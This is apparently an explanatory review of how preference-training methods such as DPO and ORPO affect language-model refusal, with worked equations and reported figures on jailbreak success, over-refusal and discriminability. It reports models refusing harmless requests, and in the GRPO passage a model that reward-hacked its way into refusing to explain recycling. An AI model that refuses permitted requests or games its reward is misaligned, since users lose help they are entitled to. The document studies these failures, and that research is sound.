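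The result depends on strong conditions. There must be a single change to the weights that raises the reward margin of every training pair, which is impossible if two pairs contradict each other. The vectors $\Phi_i$ also have to stay fixed while the weights move, and Sasaki and Sato caution that this isn't guaranteed throughout the training of a large model. Finally, training would have to continue forever to reach the direction exactly.

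Their experiments indicate how far away that limit is. They tracked how much each of 1,000 training pairs contributed to the total push. After one pass through the data, the top 10% of pairs accounted for 11 to 12% of the push in all four models tested, close to the 10% expected if all pairs contributed equally. In two GPT-2 models, that share rose to 40% and 44% after 1,000 passes. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, it reached 52% and 44% after only three. The growing concentration on a few hard pairs fits the theory. But if a developer stops after one pass, all pairs have counted about equally, and the model has moved roughly along (2, 1) in the example.

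Even in the limit, this margin is a distance in the space of the network's weights, not in the space of prompts, because each data point is the gradient vector of a training pair. Converting it into an input margin would require bounding how far the gradient vector moves when a user rewords the prompt, which is as hard as bounding the Lipschitz constant of the gap. The boundary also separates pairs whose reward margin the training update raises from pairs whose reward margin it lowers, rather than separating refusal from compliance.

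### A perfect reward margin and no refusals

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports a case in which the reward margin looked excellent but behaviour did not change. The researchers, at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, tried DPO three times to make their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests.

The most informative attempt used an earlier generation of the model, with $\beta = 0.1$. Each training pair contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer that the model itself had given. After 153 training steps, the reward margin had reached 1.03 and the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly. But it refused none of 16 harmful requests not seen in training, and its answers to a few of the training prompts had not improved either. Another attempt, which used pairs from an existing data set, over-optimised.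 An attempt that trained the newer model on about 28,000 pairs from other developers also failed to make it safe.

At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 1.03 is a shift of 10.3 nats in the sequence margin. This is a large change, since it multiplies the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer by about 30,000. Most of it came from the refusals: their part of the reward margin was 0.85, so their log-probability rose by 8.5 nats, while that of the harmful answers fell by about 1.8. But if the harmful answer led by 15 nats before training, it would still lead by 4.7 afterwards, or about 110 to 1. Sixteen compliant answers in a row would then be the expected result. This is only an illustration, because Menezes and colleagues do not give the model's starting margins. (Sixteen requests are also few. A model that refused 17% of the time would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of them.)

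Menezes and colleagues explain the failure differently. The reward margin is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to two given texts. When the model writes its own answer, the first token largely determines what follows. In their view, if a model has a strong tendency to comply, a small data set can teach it to rank the two texts perfectly without changing which token it chooses first.

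The length of the answers supports this explanation. If each token has an average probability of 0.6, a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of about −10 and a 100-token compliant answer about −51. The sequence margin is then +41 in favour of refusal, even if the model complies every time it is asked. This is possible because the margin compares only one answer of each kind, and there are far more ways to write a long compliant answer than a short refusal. So we can't infer the model's behaviour from the level of the sequence margin either, unless the two answers are representative of everything else the model might write.

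Supervised training on refusals did work, raising the newer model's refusal rate on 218 new harmful requests from between 1% and 3% to 97.2%. The trained model also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. This wasn't a controlled comparison with DPO, because the examples differed as well as the method. Still, supervised training pushes on a refusing first word according to how improbable that word currently is, while DPO's push weakens as the model makes progress from its starting point.

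### When both answers become less likely

In the Manacá case the refusals at least became more probable. As Wills and colleagues pointed out, a growing reward margin doesn't guarantee even that. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, traced the problem to the way one training step affects both answers. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected one. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

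$$\Delta \ln \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \ln \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the margin between the answers always grows or stays the same. But each answer's own change depends on $g_w \cdot g_l$, which is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. With some invented gradients and $C = 1$:

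| Length of $g_w$ | Length of $g_l$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Only the top row shows what developers want. In the middle row both answers become less probable, and in the bottom row both become more probable, which is a problem when the rejected answer is harmful. The reward margin grows in all three rows, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Yuan and colleagues observed both kinds of joint movement in models trained to summarise posts. The rejected answer often had the longer gradient, as in the middle row. They also showed that the product $g_w \cdot g_l$ grows as the two answers share more tokens.

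When both answers lose probability, the loss does not determine which other answers gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers with the same meaning. To find out where it goes, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "No", "Never" and "Maybe".

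The reason lies in the network's last layer, where each word has its own vector. They proved that a word's log-probability changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors, plus an amount that is the same for every word. Suppose the vectors have two entries, the first of which is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (1, 1). Its dot product with "No" is −1, with "Never" −3, and with "Yes" +3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, subtracting their vectors cancels most of the disagreement they share and leaves a vector that points towards agreement.

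Preference training can also reduce refusals when it is meant to increase them. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models that already refused most harmful requests to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Refusals were preferred over compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. Although the loss fell as expected, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar.

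For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The reward margin on such a pair measures the model's learned preference for one refusal over another, not for refusing over complying. Training only on these pairs caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. A developer who trains a partly safe model on its own answers will collect many pairs of refusals, and the safer the model is, the more there will be.

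### Remedies

Razin and colleagues proposed choosing the training pairs more carefully. They add up the model's internal vectors along the preferred answer to get $H_w$, do the same along the rejected answer to get $H_l$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

This score has the form of Yuan and colleagues' expression for the preferred answer, with the sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. The score perfectly ranked subsets of a general preference data set by the size of this drop, while the number of edits separating the two answers did not. Training with DPO on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised loss term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer,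 regardless of the other answer's probability, also prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less.

Several methods from 2026 change the training instead of the data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give the two answers separate weights, $d_w$ for raising the preferred one and $d_l$ for lowering the rejected one. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and is positive, the preferred answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

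$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}$$

In the middle row of the table above, $\rho$ is 0.83 and the allowed range for the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1.25 to 1.8. DPO always uses a ratio of 1, which is too low. The paper's reward calibration method moves the ratio towards $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, which is 1.5 here. With $d_w = 1.5$ and $d_l = 1$, the preferred answer changes by +1 and the rejected one by −1.5.

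Reward calibration raised the average score of DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4 on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Much of that gain came from correcting a failure of ordinary DPO, which had left the model at 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would score about 25%. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO had worked, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3.

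Yang, Zhang and colleagues aim at the level of the margin. Their method, constrained preference optimization, subtracts an extra amount from the reward margin before computing the loss, so that the preferred answer has to gain more ground. With a large enough constant $\gamma$, they prove that the optimal model puts the preferred answer ahead on every training pair. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, against 28.9% for DPO. The extra amount is $\gamma$ times the sum of one over each answer's probability under the reference model, which is hard to control for whole answers. At an average token probability of 0.6, one over the probability is about 27,000 for a 20-token answer and about $10^{22}$ for a 100-token answer. A single value of $\gamma$ would therefore demand wildly different margins from short and long answers. (Other losses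 set the target margin directly.)

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model. It proves that a measure must satisfy a certain condition to resist displacement, though that condition may not be sufficient. The resulting method, SquareDPO, reduced displacement in experiments, matched DPO on standard tests and was less prone to deteriorate with long training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) offers a separate method, ComPO, for pairs with small margins, because several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar answers.

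Adding a supervised term remains the simplest option. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds one to DPO, and the preferred answers largely kept their probability in its experiments. The paper didn't test a version without the term, so its results don't show how much the term contributed. It also cites Li (2026), who compared 20 DPO variants with the original and found that none beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons.

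The evidence that these newer methods improve safety is indirect. Chen, Wu and colleagues and Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured general ability and chat quality, while Razin and colleagues measured refusal. Preventing displacement also would not have fixed the Manacá model, because its refusals had already become several thousand times more probable.

### Refusal can erode when nobody is training it

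Developers also use preference training to make models more helpful, with data that have little to do with refusing. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured how this affects refusals a model has already learned in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They continued training one partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B in several branches, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They then gave every branch the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated chat answers.

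After fine-tuning, the branch trained on web text and the branch trained on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then reduced refusals in both:

| Harmful prompts from | Points of refusal lost, web text | Points of refusal lost, safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

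The formula for the optimum suggests one way this could happen. If general preference data teach the model that direct, informative answers earn more reward, and this carries over to harmful prompts, the reward difference on those prompts would favour compliance. At $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.3 would reduce the sequence margin by 3 nats. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training on chat answers cannot fully explain the erosion of refusals, because refusals also eroded under training that involved no chat answers. The researchers trained the same two branches with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both learned the task equally well, but the web-text branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text branch lost 6.1. The formula treats every prompt separately, so a reward for arithmetic should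 leave the answers to harmful requests unchanged. In a real network, however, all prompts share the same weights, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the prompts used in training. The objective therefore does nothing to preserve the answers to other prompts.

The two branches refused at similar rates before DPO, so the refusal rate at that point didn't predict how much refusal would survive DPO. Lu and colleagues counted refusals but did not measure logit gaps, so we don't know whether a wider gap would have predicted it. The safety text helped mainly when it came last. When web text followed it, most of the protection disappeared. The safety text also helped less when more training had come before it, and its benefit was close to zero for a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless prompts, and a separate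 classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. This means that some of the refusal that survived in the safety-text branch came from a general tendency to refuse.

### Preference training compared with other methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO combines a supervised loss on the preferred answer with a term that raises that answer's odds relative to those of the rejected one. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model, so it acts on the odds themselves rather than on how much they have changed since training began.

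Each cell below gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest, both in percent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
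| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO resisted attacks far better than the other methods on this test, and it over-refused less than plain supervised training in all three models. This fits the idea that preference training works better when the loss also raises the probability of the refusal itself. But the supervised models trained on 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO models trained on about 11,000 prompts, all from a safety data set. A model that sees only safety data has more opportunity to learn refusal, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the data.

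Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the models for three properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. None of the three methods produced all of them. ORPO also didn't always produce the least over-refusal. Gemma wrongly refused 31.6% of harmless prompts after ORPO but only 0.8% after training with reasoning, though attacks on the reasoning-trained version succeeded about eleven times as often.

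## Does safety training separate harmful from harmless requests, or only make refusal more common?

Of the Gemma models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the ORPO version resisted attacks best, while the version trained with reasoning refused the fewest harmless prompts. Their attack and refusal rates alone don't show which is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, converts these rates into separate measures of that ability and of how readily a model refuses. By these measures, the version trained with reasoning is slightly better at distinguishing the requests, but the main difference is that the ORPO version refuses far more readily.

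### Shift and separation

Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Discriminability, $d'$ (d-prime), and the criterion, $c$, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ is the same $\Phi^{-1}$ used in randomised smoothing. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 16% to about −1. A model that refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often has a $d'$ of zero. The criterion is zero when the two error rates are equal, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

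Both numbers have a simple meaning in terms of the logit gap. Suppose that the gaps on harmful prompts form a bell curve around an average of $\mu_H$, that those on harmless prompts form one around $\mu_F$, and that both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the model refuses whenever the gap is positive, then

$$d' = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_F}{\sigma}, \qquad c = -\frac{\mu_H + \mu_F}{2\sigma}$$

The average signed margin is $\mu_H$ on harmful prompts and $-\mu_F$ on harmless ones. So $d'$ is the sum of the two average signed margins divided by the spread, which makes it a normalised margin. Here are three things that training could do to an invented model:

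| | Average gap, harmful | Average gap, harmless | Spread | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | −2 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 added to every gap | 4 | 0 | 2 | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Groups moved apart | 4 | −4 | 2 | 98% | 2% | 4 | 0 |
| Every gap doubled | 4 | −4 | 4 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

The average gap on harmful prompts rises from 2 to 4 in all three cases, so a comparison that uses only harmful prompts, like Li and Liu's, can't distinguish them. Adding a constant to every gap moves the boundary between refusing and complying, while doubling every gap changes no decisions. The margin widens only when the harmful and harmless groups move farther apart relative to their spread.

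Because $d'$ and $c$ need only refusal rates, researchers can also compute them for models whose logits are not available. But the calculation assumes that the two distributions are bell curves with equal spreads. If they aren't, changing only the criterion will also change $d'$ somewhat, so a small difference in $d'$ between models with very different criteria is weak evidence that one separates harmful from harmless requests better.

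### What the refusal rates already imply

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of training methods gives the rates needed for a first test. Counting every failed attack as a refusal, and using XSTest for the harmless prompts, the values of $d'$ and $c$ are:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.4 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Supervised | −0.2 / −0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.1 / −0.3 |
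| Supervised with reasoning | 0.3 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / −0.2 | 2.3 / −0.7 | 1.4 / −0.2 |

Plain supervised training made all three models more resistant to attack but brought $d'$ close to zero. The Llama version refused harmless prompts more often than it withstood attacks, so its $d'$ on these two test sets was slightly negative. ORPO kept $d'$ within half a unit of the base model's value and lowered the criterion by 0.7 to 2.1, so most of its gain in resistance came from a greater tendency to refuse any request, harmful or harmless.

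The base models' values are probably too high, though. A base model can fail to give a harmful answer because it rambles rather than refuses, so ORPO may have separated the prompts more than the table suggests. The test is also hard, because its harmful prompts are disguised and its harmless prompts look dangerous.

*Base LLMs refuse too* gives a more favourable picture of developers' own training. The chat models in the paper refused far more harmful requests than their base models did, and no more harmless ones. Training raised $d'$ from 1.8 to 3.2, which means the models became much better at refusing the right requests. It also lowered the criterion from 1.0 to 0.3, which means they became readier to refuse. Both versions refused only 3% of the harmless requests, so those requests were probably not very close to the border.

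### System prompts mostly move the criterion

Besides training, companies use system prompts to make models refuse more. These are instructions that an application places before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how these affect $d'$ and $c$ in 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts and tested them all on the same requests. The prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague statement of the priority to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases.

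They report the effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on $d'$ | Effect on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts that told the models to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 with prompts that told them to answer directly, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. As prompts became clearer, the criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while $d'$ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A company that adds firmer safety instructions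 should therefore expect more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The experiment varied prompts, not training, but the large differences between models suggest that how developers build them affects $d'$. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Llama-3.3-70B further on examples of reasoning. On the same 850 requests, $d'$ was 2.29 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 for DeepSeek's version. So further training for a purpose other than safety can remove much of a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

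The highest value, 4.08 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is much less certain. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested Gemini and the other two proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Eight of the 28 requests they used to compare all the models were unsafe. If a model refused seven of these instead of all eight under every prompt in a family, its $d'$ for that family would be about 1.3 lower, more than the difference between Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3.14). The main result doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten open models, the prompt family had an effect of 0.360 on the criterion and 0.063 on $d'$.

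The measured $d'$ also depends on what counts as a refusal. Clarifying questions and safe alternatives count as non-refusals, so a model that responds to harmful requests with them gets a lower $d'$. This may partly explain why prompts that encouraged clarifying questions had a lower average $d'$ (2.28) than prompts that encouraged direct answers (2.46). A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the first round of labelling without seeing the requests. A human rater who checked 105 responses agreed with the final labels on 68.6% of them, and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

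### Refusals alone, and refusals with harmless neighbours

*Safety for Whom?* varies the training data to try to make Qwen3-8B refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training first used only refusals of manipulative political prompts. Unsafe responses on three general test sets of harmful prompts fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Refusals of new manipulative political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%.

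Each set of harmful prompts, paired with XSTest, gives an estimate:

| Harmful prompts | What counts as a hit | $d'$ before | $d'$ after | $c$ before | $c$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Response not unsafe | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 | −1.8 |
| Political | Response refuses | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | −0.8 |

The criterion falls by 2.5 in both cases, and $d'$ doesn't rise in either. This is close to adding a constant to every gap.

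The estimate for general prompts is rough, because a response can be safe without being a refusal. If Qwen had refused only half of those prompts before training, and had given harmless answers to another quarter, its initial $d'$ would be 2.1 and training would have raised it slightly. The political estimate doesn't have this problem, because one classifier, WildGuard, scored refusals for both the political and the harmless prompts. But that estimate compares political prompts with harmless prompts on other subjects.

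A better test uses harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject. The researchers generated 1,539 such pairs for testing. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. Many people would want an assistant to write that argument, but a particular application chose to treat it as harmful. The researchers then added about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, without their harmful counterparts.

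| Model and training | Harmful half refused | Harmless half refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, refusals only | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with harmless halves | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, refusals and general data | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, with harmless halves | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.4 | −0.2 |

In both models the criterion rose, which accounts for the slightly lower refusal rates on harmful prompts, but $d'$ also rose by more than a full unit. For Qwen, the harmful prompts lost 0.24 standard deviations of signed margin and the harmless ones gained 1.29. This gain in separation is far larger than the variation between training runs. When the researchers repeated similar runs with another random seed, refusals of the harmless halves changed by at most 6.5 percentage points. Before the added data, the DeepSeek model refused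 nearly everything on these political subjects, whatever the user's intent. Testing it only on the harmful halves would have shown an 85% refusal rate and missed its refusals of harmless requests.

The models learned to separate harmful from harmless political requests more precisely, but this didn't extend far beyond political requests. In the DeepSeek comparison, the refusal rate on XSTest prompts went from 18.0% to 19.2%, and in a matching comparison with Qwen it stayed at 13.2%.

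Changing which model writes the example answers can also reduce over-refusal. Replacing another model's answers with ones that Qwen wrote itself and WildGuard checked cut refusals of XSTest prompts from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe responses also rose modestly, so part of that improvement may be a change in the criterion.

### How much ordinary data to mix in

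Menezes and colleagues needed three attempts to find a mixture of data that made the Brazilian model Manacá refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. Each attempt used the same 1,539 examples of refusals. They tested it on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, so the values below are very approximate. (Because $z$ is infinite at 100%, they use the same correction as Gupta and Tanwisuth's figures, which adds half a refusal to each count and one prompt to each total.)

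| Training mixture | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% general data | 100% | 50.0% | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| 48.7% general data | 87.5% | 23.5% | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| 48.3% general data, more examples of helping | 93.8% | 11.8% | 2.5 | −0.1 |

Adding general data made the model less likely to refuse but barely changed $d'$. The model had been refusing legitimate requests, such as how to help a friend in crisis, so for the third attempt the researchers nearly doubled the examples of helping with legitimate requests, from 145 to 280, and repeated those about people in crisis. This time the model made both kinds of error, refusing some harmless requests and complying with some harmful ones. The pattern matches the political pairs, where harmless prompts close to the border also raised $d'$, but with so few test requests it could be chance.

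Menezes and colleagues then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%, in six training runs. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.4% at 10% general data to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful requests at shares up to 30%, and 14 or 15 of them at higher shares. Between 10% and 50%, $d'$ went from 2.3 to 2.5, well within the noise, while $c$ went from −0.7 to 0.2. They recommend a share of 40%, but say the upturn at 60% may be noise because they tested each mixture on so few requests. They trained on each mixture only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between training runs.

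### Why refusal training reaches harmless prompts

Training on harmful prompts can change the answers to harmless ones because all prompts share the same weights. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, work out when this happens. They take a harmless prompt that a model tends to refuse, and consider its sequence margin, where a higher value is worse because the right answer is to help. One small training step on harmful examples changes this margin by approximately

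$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar g$ is the average loss gradient over the harmful examples. The other two gradients belong to the harmless prompt: $g_{\text{refuse}}$ is the one that training would use to make the model refuse it, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the one that would make the model help. So the harmless prompt moves towards refusal if learning to refuse harmful prompts resembles learning to refuse this prompt more than it resembles learning to help with it.

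Suppose that for "How to kill a python process", $\bar g \cdot g_{\text{refuse}}$ is 5 and $\bar g \cdot g_{\text{help}}$ is 1, and that $\eta$ is 0.1. The step then adds 0.4 nats to the margin in favour of refusal. For a question about cooking pasta, both products might be close to zero, so the margin would barely change.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful examples were very similar to one another, so their effects add up over many training steps. They were also more similar to the gradients for refusing wrongly refused harmless prompts than to the gradients for answering them, and had little in common with gradients from plainly harmless prompts. Safety training therefore shifts the gap between refusing and complying most on harmless prompts that look harmful, rather than equally on all prompts. Ordinary helpfulness tests seldom include such prompts.

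The formula describes a training step on harmful examples only. If the training data also contain over-refused prompts with helpful answers, those examples counteract the step, and the experiments suggest that this can be enough to separate harmful from harmless requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues gave three chat models ordinary supervised training on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 over-refused ones. Llama-2-13B-Chat then complied with 59.0% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 20.0%, while its score on a collection of four safety test sets stayed at 99.8%. It also complied with more of the prompts in OKTest (72.0% to 94.0%) and CoCoNot (68.1% to 85.0%), neither of which supplied any training examples. The improvement therefore carried over to new sources, unlike the one from political pairs, which may be because the over-refused examples came from three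 different collections.

### The case that alignment separates by design

There is also a theoretical argument that training on preferences should separate harmful from harmless prompts. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret common training losses as estimates of a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between preferred answers, $D^+$, and rejected ones, $D^-$. In their analysis, DPO estimates a divergence specific to that method, while the related methods KTO and BCO estimate the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, respectively.

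The version based on KL divergence shows how this works. In the general formula of Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[e^{\,r-1}\big], \qquad r = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ among the preferred and the rejected answers. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best value for that answer:

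$$r = 1 + \ln\frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}$$

Substituting this back into the loss gives minus the KL divergence between $D^+$ and $D^-$, so minimising the loss also estimates the divergence.

Suppose the training data contain both harmful prompts, for which people prefer refusals, and harmless ones, for which they prefer helpful answers. For harmful prompts, suppose a particular refusal has a probability of 0.99 in the preferred set and 0.01 in the rejected set, with the reverse for harmless prompts. The best value of $r$ for that refusal is then 5.6 on a harmful prompt and −3.6 on a harmless one. To produce both values for the same words, a model must distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so training on such data implicitly includes a classification task, even though the loss has no explicit term for it.

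The same calculation implies that we should expect no separation if every training prompt is harmful. The loss is then lowest when the model raises refusals on those prompts, and it doesn't penalise raising them everywhere else. Haldar, Wang and colleagues found that data contrasting compliance with refusal led to stronger separation than standard preference data. The result describes an ideal end point of training, and $r$ measures change since the reference model. As with any reward margin, it therefore doesn't guarantee that the final answer is right.

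Haldar, Mei and colleagues measured separation in Qwen2.5-7B as the Bhattacharyya distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. This distance is zero for identical distributions and grows as their overlap shrinks. The distance was 2.48 before training.

| Training method | Separation afterwards | Attack success, automated jailbreak | Attack success, SALAD prompts |
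|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.62 | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21.3% | 68.4% |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14.3% | 45.0% |

All four methods increased the separation, and those that increased it more were also more resistant to the automated jailbreak. The relation is less consistent on SALAD, another collection of harmful prompts, where DPO did worse than GRPO. One of the paper's new methods had a separation of only 6.31, but its attack success rates on the two tests were 1.5% and 17.0%, far lower than BCO's.

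These numbers don't show whether refusals became more accurate, because the tests measured successful attacks and general ability but not refusals of harmless requests. Safety training can increase those refusals too. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training reinforces those that score above average. After this training, a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters refused even to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Haldar, Mei and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the model had found answers that score well without being good. When they combined the same kind of training with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model answered the recycling question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers.

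### Information that the answers don't use

A model can also separate two groups internally without using the difference in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied this in a task unrelated to refusal, in which six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training, lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average.

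The effect was the opposite on another task, in which the models judged whether statements containing a negation were true. The internal classifiers were perfect or nearly perfect for every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. So $d'$ can increase without new knowledge. Training may instead connect an answer to a distinction that the base model already makes.

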